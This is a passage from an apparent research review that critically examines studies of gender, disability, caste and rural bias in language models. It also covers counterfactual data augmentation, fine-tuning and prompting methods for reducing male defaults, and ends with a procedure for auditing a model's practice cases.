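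Nearly all the conversations about disabled candidates (99.7%) contained at least one of these harms, but so did 43.3% of those about a candidate with no disability. Both figures are high partly because the labels covered subtle and implicit cases. The paper's most striking number, a 58-fold increase in tokenism, is less informative than it looks because the comparison group was a single profile with 60 conversations. Since no rate can exceed 100%, at most one of those 60 conversations can have contained tokenism.

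The disability-specific harms were already so common that mentioning the candidate's gender could hardly make them more so. Tokenism had more room to rise. It was 24% more common when the disabled candidate was a woman or transgender than when the profile gave only a disability. When the candidate was also Dalit, a caste that faces severe discrimination in India, tokenism was 51% more common than for disability alone. In one conversation generated by OLMo 2, a manager worries that being "a Dalit woman and blind" could cause problems in the interview and at work.

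These percentages combine women with transgender candidates. When Phutane and colleagues discuss individual genders, they compare disabled transgender candidates with disabled men and find more tokenism toward the transgender candidates. The study is therefore only weak evidence about disabled women in particular.

Phutane and colleagues conclude that the harms compound when identities combine. Their design can't show an interaction for gender, because none of the 47 profiles describes a woman without a disability.

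The models may also have defaulted to men when a profile gave no gender. The candidates were called Jay or Kiran, names the researchers chose as gender-neutral, but in several published excerpts the managers call the candidate "he" or "him". If the models usually treated these candidates as men, the 24% increase is partly a comparison with disabled men. The excerpts are too few to show how often this happened.

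### Pictures of women and men

The audit by Panda and colleagues, published in January 2026, is better suited to testing whether gender and disability interact, because it covers women and men both with and without a suggested disability. They gave 15 models 200 synthetic pictures of Black and White women and men in matching scenes, such as working at a desk. Each model described each picture once with no mention of disability, then nine more times, each time with an instruction to consider that the person "may have" a particular type of disability. The pictures showed no sign of one.

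The most common problem was speculation. In the researchers' illustration, the neutral description is of a person using a computer in a tidy office, while the speculative one says the person seems "withdrawn and tense". A language model compared each description with the neutral one and flagged speculation in 2.7% of cases for GPT-4o and up to 94.3% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4o's figure is low partly because it wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 41.7% of cases.

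The method probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt told the models to take a disability into account, so some of the speculation came from following that instruction. Panda and colleagues also didn't test an unrelated detail, such as being left-handed, which might have prompted speculation too. The judging model had only the neutral description to compare against, not the pictures, so it could have mistaken a correct new detail for an invention. But these problems apply to both women and men, so they are less likely to explain a difference between the two.

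Mentioning a disability led to more speculation about men than about women. The models made the most unsupported claims about White men and kept closest to the visible facts when describing Black women. On this measure, the models described disabled women more accurately than disabled men.

Inspirational and pitying language was much rarer, appearing in less than 5% of descriptions for most models. Women received slightly more inspirational language than men. Panda and colleagues report that both kinds appeared disproportionately in descriptions of Black women, but also that White people received slightly more of them than Black people. Both findings can be true only if the models used very little such language for Black men.

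## Women in cities and in the countryside

When a prompt doesn't say where someone lives, language models tend to assume it's a city. For example, in the test where models guessed the attributes of disabled users, they nearly always chose "urban" over "rural". Researchers have studied in some detail where in a city models expect to find women and men. Several studies also show that models treat rural people differently from urban people, but very few tests cover rural women separately.

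### Kitchens for women, garages for men

*SPAGBias*, published in April 2026, covers 62 kinds of urban space: 43 public ones, such as bus stops and hospitals, and 19 private ones, such as kitchens and garages. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Llama 3, Qwen2, Phi-3 and DeepSeek in English, using three measures of bias.

The researchers first measured the models' stated answers. They asked each model 30 times per space whether men or women were more likely to be there, and counted a space as biased if the answers were more one-sided than chance would explain, meaning a split of about 23 to 7 or wider. Phi-3 was biased on all 62 spaces, DeepSeek on 32, and the other four models on 55 to 59. GPT-4 declined to answer about a quarter of the time.

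These counts are a poor guide to what the models would write unprompted, because the models had to answer "men" or "women". When the researchers also offered "neither", GPT-3.5 chose it more than 80% of the time. Listing women before men often reversed the answer for fairly neutral spaces such as bedrooms and bus stops, but did so less often for strongly stereotyped spaces.

The second measure was the probability a model gave to words for men and for women. Feminist geographers describe a traditional division between public spaces for men and private spaces for women, but only Phi-3 linked private spaces as a whole with women. In public spaces, two models leaned towards men, two leaned towards women and two leaned neither way. The models associated particular rooms and places with men or women.

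| | Linked with women | Linked with men |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Kitchen, children's room, walk-in closet | Garage, game room, yard |
| Public | Beauty salon, mall, hospital | Sports field, gym, pool |

A test that compared only the home with the outside world could miss this pattern, because the kitchen and the garage would cancel each other out. The six models largely associated the same spaces with each gender, with correlations above 0.6 between every pair.

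### Who acts and who leads

For the third measure, GPT-4 wrote 5,580 stories of up to 30 words. For each space, it wrote 30 stories about a man, 30 about a woman and 30 about both. Software then measured how often the characters performed actions rather than having actions done to them. In stories about one person, men performed the action about 80% of the time and women about 50%, in both private and public spaces.

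GPT-4o also assigned each character in the mixed stories one of four roles. It agreed with human researchers on 95 of 100 sampled entries.

| Role | Men, private | Women, private | Men, public | Women, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 44% | 35% | 31% | 36% |
| Supporter | 17% | 37% | 12% | 26% |
| Observer | 38% | 28% | 50% | 32% |
| Dependent | 1% | under 1% | 6% | 6% |

In stories set in public spaces, men were the grammatical subjects of more actions, but women more often led. For example, a man who watches a woman dance is the subject of "watches" but only an observer in the story. The paper describes the private stories as a traditional hierarchy, with men leading and women supporting. But men were also more often observers in these stories, and on the paper's scale from 0 (dependent) to 3 (leader), men averaged 2.05 and women 2.07.

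The paper also oversimplifies the vocabulary when it associates men with cold, gloomy words and women with vibrant, sensory ones. In public spaces, "lonely" did appear more often in stories about men (80 times) than in stories about women (37 times). But in private spaces, "vibrant" also appeared more often in stories about men (15 times) than in stories about women (seven times).

### Tracing the associations through training

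The researchers looked for the same associations at three stages of training. In C4, a large collection of web text, words for women appeared disproportionately often with private spaces, and words for men with public ones. Before instruction tuning (training on example instructions and answers), Llama 3 8B strongly favoured men for all kinds of space. Afterwards it favoured women for some kinds, but the link between women and kitchens largely remained. OLMo showed a similar pattern, as post-training made women appear more often but left the stereotyped order of jobs in place.

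The last stage involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Two openly available reward models scored "women" higher for the kitchen and "men" higher for the garage, and their higher-scoring answers matched for 17 of the 19 private spaces. The comparison records only which answer scored higher, so a near tie counts as much as a wide gap.

*SPAGBias* concludes that training embeds and reinforces the bias at every stage. The evidence does not fully support this, because the corpus, the Llama models and the reward models don't come from a single training process. The researchers acknowledge that their tracing shows trends, not causes.

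### Exaggeration and practical use

The paper also argues that models greatly exaggerate real differences. For example, men make up about a third of nursing home residents in the United States, but the six models gave men an average probability of only 2.2%. But the question was who was *more likely* to be there, so even a perfectly informed model would give men a probability near zero.

In a more informative test of planning advice, GPT-4, Qwen2 and DeepSeek had to choose between two proposed facilities for a community with mostly male or mostly female residents. GPT-4 justified its choice with an association between gender and place in 94.5% of its answers, Qwen2 in 74% and DeepSeek in 52.5%. Mentioning the residents' gender makes a model more likely to use it, but a planner who followed this advice could still end up building sports fields only where most residents are men.

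When asked instead to describe the typical user of a place, the same models mostly left gender out. The researchers count this as a failure to reflect real differences between users.

All 62 spaces in the study are urban, so it does not measure which gender models associate with a field, a well or a village clinic.

### What models assume about rural people

Language models tend to rate large, developed cities as typical. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, had ten open models rate how typical anonymous profiles of real cities were. The cities rated most typical had a median population of about 500,000, compared with 110,000 for cities worldwide. The study did not cover villages or gender.

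Dialects provide a more direct test because Germans have long associated them with rural life. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) presented ten models with two writers, one who used standard German and one who used a dialect. The test covered seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. In one version, the prompt named the dialect, and in the other, it contained matching passages in dialect and standard German, based on 350 Wikipedia texts.

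The models then matched adjectives to the writers and made decisions about them, such as who should buy a home among open fields and who among skyscrapers. Another decision was who should visit a recruitment stall for farmworkers and who one for psychiatrists. The decision score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{S - C}{S + C}$$

where $S$ is the number of decisions that follow the stereotype and $C$ the number that go against it. When the prompt named the dialect, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.89 on rural homes, so it chose the rural option for the dialect writer about 94% of the time. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 on jobs, steering dialect writers almost always towards work that needs less education. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on jobs from the writing alone.

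Spelling mistakes don't explain the adjective results, because the negative associations were weaker when the researchers replaced the dialect passages with standard German containing random errors. But the decision test probably exaggerates the bias, as did the choice of workshops for Julia and Ben. The link with rural homes is also partly reasonable, since dialects are more common outside cities, but it is harder to justify assuming that someone who writes in Bavarian should pick crops rather than practise psychiatry.

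Bui and colleagues did not test women separately. They mention signs that Llama 3.1 8B tended to portray dialect writers as men, and they cite earlier research finding that dialect speakers are disproportionately male and older. If models represent a rural speaker as an older man, results about "dialect speakers" may be weak evidence of how models treat rural women.

Rural students may also get simpler explanations. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models, including GPT-4o, explained maths and science problems to students described by attributes such as gender, income and place. The models gave urban students more complex explanations, and the largest gap was 0.32 standard deviations, from Qwen 2.5 32B for Indian students. Gender made no significant difference in most tests. Simpler text isn't necessarily worse, but the models had no information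 about how well the students understood the subject.

These averages for place and gender don't show how rural women fared. The study used 100 profiles per country, spread about evenly over three genders and three kinds of place, so only about 11 of the Indian profiles would have been rural women. The published example of a large gap compares two men, a wealthy student from a big city and a poor rural student with a disability.

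### Rural women asking for financial advice

Evidence about rural women comes mainly from India. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 GPT-4o responses to the same request for financial advice, made in the name of different invented people. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following its advice. One set of 7,020 responses varied gender, caste, age, education, employment and rural or urban residence.

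GPT-4o predicted that, after the advice, men would have more wealth, income and savings combined than women, by an average of 53,200 rupees in rural areas and 136,400 in urban ones. But a few very large estimates, mostly for older people, raise these averages. The published gaps and percentages imply the following medians.

| Residence | Women | Men | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 68,000 rupees | 75,000 rupees | 10% |
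| Not stated | 85,000 rupees | 120,000 rupees | 41% |
| Urban | 135,000 rupees | 145,000 rupees | 7% |

At the median, place mattered far more than gender. The urban woman had about twice as much as the rural woman, who had only 7,000 rupees less than the rural man. Men's lead was smaller in rural areas in rupees but larger as a percentage, so it is unclear whether living in the countryside made the gender gap better or worse.

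The middle row suggests that when residence wasn't stated, GPT-4o treated men more like city dwellers and women more like villagers. However, in a smaller set of responses that didn't mention caste, the median for women whose residence wasn't stated was about 130,000 rupees, far above the 70,000 for rural women. GPT-4o often reused the same few round amounts, so small differences in the responses can change the median a lot.

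The assumption that people live in cities is clearer in the averages from that smaller set. After the advice, people whose residence was not stated had an average wealth of about 296,000 rupees, almost the same as the average for urban people (302,000) and far more than for rural people (123,000). A rural woman who doesn't say where she lives may therefore get advice meant for someone much richer.

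Mahajan reports that naming the person's district cut men's lead in average total resources from 47% to 8%, and concludes that place strongly affects the model's assumptions. Age could also explain the drop, because everyone in the district test was 25, whereas the other tests included people up to 70. Among 25-year-olds whose district was not given, men's median lead was only about 7%.

The advice sometimes followed stereotypes. In one published pair, GPT-4o told the man to look for part-time work in nearby towns or with local businesses, and the woman to try tailoring, tutoring or selling homemade products. Another woman was advised to consider a small rural business, such as organic farming or handicrafts. These examples were chosen to illustrate a difference, and chance could explain any one of them. An AI judge flagged bias in nearly all pairs, 97% of rural ones and 98% of urban ones,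 so its results can't show whether rural women get more stereotyped advice.

Every person in the dataset was identified as either a man or a woman, so the study can't show which gender GPT-4o defaults to when it advises "a villager". The study of eating disorders described earlier also varied both gender and place, but the reversal it found involved ethnicity. Further tests could cover farming advice for women and pregnancy care in villages, but few seem to have been published.

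### Why rural women are easy to miss

Rural women are scarce in the material that developers and researchers use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that 68.8% of Indians lived in rural areas in 2011, but internet use is higher and training data denser in cities. Online surveys also underrepresent rural people. Respondents to the Facebook survey used in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* were more urban than their countries' populations.

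A survey with too few rural people and too few women will have especially few rural women. Suppose 20% of the respondents in a survey of 1,000 people in India are rural, and 30% of both rural and urban respondents are women. Only 60 respondents will be rural women, compared with about 340 in a representative sample. The margin of error for their answers will be about 13 percentage points instead of five. Giving their answers more weight would correct their share of the total but would not reduce the margin of error.

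Official statistics undercount women's informal work, so they can hide rural women's work too. A woman who looks after her family's animals without pay, for example, may appear in the records as a housewife.

Many tests also leave out where people live. The study by Rahul and colleagues described 10,000 invented Indians by six identity attributes, but place of residence was not one of them. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese models on patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), a study of South Asian languages, broke down its results by gender, religion, marital status and children. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes stereotypes about urban and rural people, but it combines gender with age and religion, not with place.

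*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues, without test results, that a hiring model could pass separate checks on caste and gender and still select too few Dalit women from rural Bihar. The book adds that somebody who knows the local context has to choose which combinations to test. Including rural or urban residence need not make a study larger. Rahul and colleagues assigned most attributes independently, so they could have given each of their 10,000 invented people a rural or urban home without adding more people.

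## Ways to reduce the defaults

Developers can reduce a male default by changing a model's training text, training the model further, or adding an instruction to its prompts. Each method can change how often a model writes about women, but researchers have found it hard to reach a target share of women in stories, and they disagree about what that share should be.

### Swapping genders in the training text

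A simple way to balance a body of text is to copy its sentences with the genders swapped, a method that *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) calls counterfactual data augmentation. In the basic version, which *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes, a program swaps the words in 124 pairs such as "man" and "woman". The model then learns from both "the woman cleaned the kitchen" and "the man cleaned the kitchen".

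Swapping gendered words without regard to context produces mistakes. "Her" can become "his" or "him", so the program has to analyse the grammar to swap "her teacher was proud of her" correctly. It also has to leave alone words that refer to a named person, or "Queen Elizabeth" becomes "King Elizabeth". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports mistakes in 22 of 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4%), mostly pronouns that no longer matched a name. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives "he gave birth" as an example of a swapping mistake.

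Such mistakes matter more in medicine. Researchers who swap the gender of test patients can first remove cases where the swap would cause errors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* excludes cases that mention ovarian or prostate cancer, menstruation or pregnancy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses a prompt that exchanges words such as "mother" and "father" and leaves the rest of the medical content unchanged. This works for its example of a 66-year-old who becomes short of breath after a hip replacement. The same rule would introduce errors if applied to a whole pharmacology textbook, for example by changing pregnant women taking valproate into pregnant men.

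If developers swap the sexes in training text, a filter could catch errors such as pregnant men, but it is harder to catch true statements about sex differences that the swap makes false. For example, women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have no chest pressure. A model trained on both this statement and its swapped version might learn that there is no difference. Swapping can also create false evidence. If a textbook describes a trial of a heart drug in 5,000 men, the swapped copy describes a trial in 5,000 women that nobody ran. The male default would then be harder to detect, because the text would seem to contain the missing research.

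Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested swapping from the start of training. They used a small model that fills in blanks, because training it takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard model of that type. Words for men made up 2.07% of their training text and words for women 1.03%. Adding a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made the text about 59% longer. They also trained a control model on text with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated.

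The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the plain duplicates reduced it only slightly, so gender balance probably caused most of the reduction. Both slowed the model's learning at first, probably because of the repetition. Training with four random seeds gave similar results. In another version, a second model rewrote sentences and randomly changed the gender or race of the people in them. This reduced bias further and slightly improved the model's command of language.

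However, the bias scores measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, not how often it makes a person of unspecified gender a man. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, which developers would then need to confirm on larger models.

Word-swapped sentences can also sound unnatural, and a model trained on them may write worse. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then removed the rewrites whose meaning was most uncertain to the smaller model they were training. In five small models, this reduced bias more than plain swapping did and didn't harm the models' language ability.

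A model that rewrites training text may add its own biases. Trhlik and colleagues suspected this when they had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences in their training text and bias fell only slightly. Deleting those sentences reduced bias much more.

### Adding text about women

Developers can also add text by or about women. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* includes what may be an accidental example. One of its eight models, UlizaLlama3, is a version of Llama 3 8B that developers adapted to African languages and fine-tuned on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers.

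When the task changed from direct questions to stories, N-ATLaS moved 0.75 towards men on the scale from −2 to +2. UlizaLlama3 was the only model that moved towards women, by 0.26. Kazemi and colleagues see this as a sign that the training text matters.

That is plausible, but the comparison isn't a controlled test. UlizaLlama3 answered in Swahili and N-ATLaS in Hausa and Yoruba, and the size of the shift varied between these languages across the whole study. The paper says the two models share a localisation strategy, but it describes different training for each. UlizaLlama3 had an extra round of pre-training and was then trained on real conversations, while N-ATLaS was trained on machine-translated examples that people had checked.

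UlizaLlama3's shift is also only borderline significant (p = 0.050), and it is relative to the model's own direct answers. A model whose direct answers were heavily male could move towards women and still write mostly about men. A better test would fine-tune two copies of the same model on equal amounts of Swahili conversation, one on conversations mainly with mothers and the other on conversations with a mixture of people.

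Adding text about women doesn't help if the text is faulty. In HerHealthEval, the women's health benchmark, the original labels on French and Arabic messages worsened the model's judgement of urgency, and correcting them reversed this.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen share

A developer who wants half of the nurses in a model's answers to be women has to train for a property of the answers as a group. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this and tests it on four small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, using 39 occupations in the United Kingdom and the United States.

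1. The researchers choose a target for each occupation, either its real shares of men and women or an even split.
2. They build a set of example answers with those shares. If the target is 99% men, 99 of every 100 answers are about a man.
3. They put a marker for the person's gender, called a steering token, at the start of each answer. They also pair the answer with a rejected one about the other gender.
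4. They train the model towards two goals. The first is to give each marker the same probability as its target share. The second is to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, which should teach the model to write text that fits the marker.
5. When someone uses the model, it draws a marker at random and then writes the answer.

For the first goal, training minimises a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

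$$D = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{p_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the target share for gender $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to that gender's marker. If the target is an even split and the model gives "male" 90%, $D$ is 0.51. At 60% it is 0.02, and at 50% it is zero. Training therefore penalizes large departures from the target most heavily.

The table shows how far the share of women was from the American target, in percentage points and averaged across occupations. Simple fine-tuning used the example answers alone. Preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

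| Model and target | Original | Simple fine-tuning | Preference training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, real shares | 13 | 25 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, even split | 31 | 5 | 50 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real shares | 13 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, even split | 36 | 5 | 50 | 9 |

A gap of 50 points from an even split means the model gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. Jiang and colleagues explain that preference training tends to make a model settle on one best answer. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that preference training failed where simple fine-tuning succeeded. Each of its fine-tuning examples combined a word for assertiveness with a word for warmth.

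Across all four models and both countries, the new method came closer to the real shares than simple fine-tuning did in seven of eight comparisons. When the target was an even split, it came closer in only four of eight. A developer who just wants equal numbers may therefore not need the more complicated method.

These results come from prompts that explicitly asked for a gender. When the researchers asked for a story about a day in a worker's life, training made almost no difference. Qwen 2.5 7B's gap from an even split in the United States stayed at 38 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 38 to 37. A developer who tested only the direct answers would have thought the problem was largely solved. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between jobs and genders are harder to override in longer texts.

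The method had little effect on general ability, although Qwen 2.5 7B's score for following instructions fell from 67.6% to 65.2%. One of the four tests, on general knowledge, could hardly have detected a loss, because the original model scored only 27% and guessing among four options would give 25%. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which users of closed models don't have. Its only gender markers are male and female, so it gives a model no way to leave someone's gender open.

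Training can affect how a model writes about women as well as how often. Gadhia and colleagues prompted OLMo 3 to write stories about workers of a stated gender. Compared with the model before post-training, the content of stories about men was 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied after each of the three stages. For stories about women, it was 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, with no significant gain after the later two.

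### Asking for balance in the prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can add an instruction. Kazemi and colleagues tested this by repeating their requests for scripts and other media in four conditions. In one, they added no instruction. In the other three, they asked the model either to include balanced representation across genders, to match the actual demographics of the role in that country, or not to default to a male protagonist.

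Without an instruction, the gender of GPT-5.1's characters had a correlation of 0.45 with local opinion across the 22 roles. Asking for balance reduced it to −0.22, and telling the model not to default to a man reduced it to −0.09. Both instructions overshot towards women in every model except UlizaLlama3. Asking for realism avoided this but did not reliably improve the correlation, which changed by between −0.19 and +0.01 across the models.

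The fall in correlation is not in itself a failure, because if a model made exactly half the people in every role women, its characters would no longer follow local opinion at all. The overshoot is the clearer problem, and the wording probably contributed to it. A model that writes one script at a time has no access to the others, so the easiest way to avoid a default man is to write about a woman every time.

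The study had no neutral control, such as an instruction to write vivid dialogue. Any added sentence might change a model's choice of characters, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning gender.

Stating exact shares in the prompt is unreliable too. When Jiang and colleagues asked for an even split in American jobs, Llama 3.1 8B's gap fell from 36 points to 24, but Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 31 to 41.

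*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) tested prompts that included models' own explanations of bias. With these prompts, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of 25 occupations. Choosing each character's gender by coin toss would produce such an even split only about 16% of the time, so Claude evidently balanced each batch as a whole. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many stories about women for 17 of the 25 occupations. But the models had only a small gender gap even without the explanations, so the experiment is weak evidence that they help.

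Software outside the model can also control how many women appear. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes an image system that starts from an openly stated target and writes a separate prompt for each group. In its examples, images of librarians and social workers changed from mostly women to a more even mix. The same approach should work for text, since a program can put "a woman" in half of the prompts, but it controls only the number of women, not how the stories portray them.

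In medicine, Omar and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found that only seven had tried to reduce bias. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities. In one of them, Bakkum and colleagues got more diverse practice cases from GPT-3.5 by repeatedly refining their prompts. That is encouraging for teachers, but the models are old, and failed attempts may have gone unpublished.

### What share should a model aim for?

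In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create an American chief executive 30 times each. Women made up between 77% and 100% of each model's characters, compared with 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the population. Every model exceeded both figures, so choosing one or the other as the target changes only the size of the gap. If a model made 40% of its chief executives women, the choice would determine whether it had too many women or too few.

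Equal shares of men and women suit fiction because invented chief executives do not have to match the proportions of real ones. A story can describe the job accurately whatever the character's gender, and an equal split does not require reliable statistics on who holds the job. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* gives the example of a sitcom about a young professional in New York, where one could argue that the lead should be equally likely to be a man or a woman.

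Equal shares have the weakness of depending on which categories are listed. With two genders, each gets half, but if the list also includes non-binary people, each gets a third, although the population hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues prefer to give every resident of the place named in the prompt equal weight. This hardly differs from an even split for men and women in the United States, but the choice matters much more for race, religion and sexual orientation. Replacing population shares with equal ones changed the models' scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither rule makes sense for diseases, since either would make half of all invented patients with severe haemophilia women.

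Actual statistics are the obvious choice for diseases, because a medical student who sees practice cases in realistic proportions learns which patients to expect in the clinic. Statistics also suit anyone who uses a model to simulate a workforce.

For other uses, Zheng and colleagues object that workforce figures partly result from unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination. Even accurate figures may not be a good standard for fiction.

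A survey of local opinion can include informal jobs and housework that official figures miss, and stories that match its results may seem more familiar to local readers. But Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model tuned to local opinion would reproduce patterns that people may be trying to change. If most people in a country believe that doctors are men, children there would keep reading about male doctors even as more women qualify.

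Asking the user is best when the prompt concerns a real person. A woman who asks about her chest pain can give her sex, her age and whether she is pregnant, which is more reliable than guessing from statistics. But questions are a nuisance when they don't affect the answer, and some people would rather not share these details. Asking also helps little when a teacher wants 50 practice cases, because the teacher then has to decide what share of them should involve women.

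Leaving gender open only partly avoids the choice of gender. Allowing models to abstain removed many of the forced guesses in Tsintsiper and colleagues' vignettes. But in the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, neutral wording left very few female characters.

No single target fits all these uses. Prevalence is the best starting point for practice cases, and equal shares of male and female characters are easy to defend for bedtime stories. When personal advice differs for men and women, the model should ask which applies or give both answers. Kazemi and colleagues argue that the choice belongs to the people who deploy a model, to policymakers and to the communities it affects, rather than to its evaluators.

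### A procedure for testing a model

Suppose a medical school in Kenya wants to use a model to write practice cases about heart disease. Its staff should first test the model with the requests that teachers will actually make, in both Swahili and English if teachers use both. Native speakers should check the prompts for words that imply a gender.

The staff should choose the baseline before they generate any cases, so the results can't influence the choice. Zheng and colleagues divide this choice into four decisions, which the school could make as follows.

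| Decision | The school's answer |
|---|---|
| What to count, and for what purpose | The main patient in each case, for teaching |
| Whose representation matters | People in Kenya who have the disease |
| How much weight each person gets | The same for everyone |
| Which data to use | A hospital register, after checking whether it misses women |

If doctors often overlook heart disease in women, a register of diagnosed patients will contain too few women. The staff should decide in advance how to count cases that don't reveal the patient's sex.

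The school also needs enough cases and more than one version of each prompt. With 400 cases per language, the margin of error for the share of women is about five percentage points either way. Kazemi and colleagues used five wordings of each request and ran each model twice. If the school also wants to test an instruction such as "include women", it should run the same prompts with no instruction and with an unrelated instruction of similar length.

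If another model labels each patient's sex, the staff need to check its labels in every language. The model that Kazemi and colleagues used as a judge scored 0.97 out of 1 on texts with a single main character, but 0.75 when it also had to decide whether a text had a single main character. An easy check is to generate some texts with the gender stated in the prompt and see whether the judge identifies it correctly. Gadhia and colleagues did this with 9,600 stories, and their judge was right for 90.5% of them. Counting pronouns would have worked less well, because 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

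The report should break the results down by age, place and other relevant attributes, with a margin of error for each group. If only 40 of the 400 patients are women over 70, the margin for any percentage within that group is about 15 points. The staff can generate more cases about older women or state that the result is uncertain. A clinician should also read a sample of the cases and check the symptoms, tests and doses against evidence on women, because patient counts don't show whether those details are correct.

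The school should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, since each stage of OLMo 3's post-training changed how it wrote about women and men. The prompts, settings and judge should stay the same, so that a different result reflects a change in the model. With 400 cases before and 400 after, a change of less than about seven percentage points in the share of women could be due to chance.
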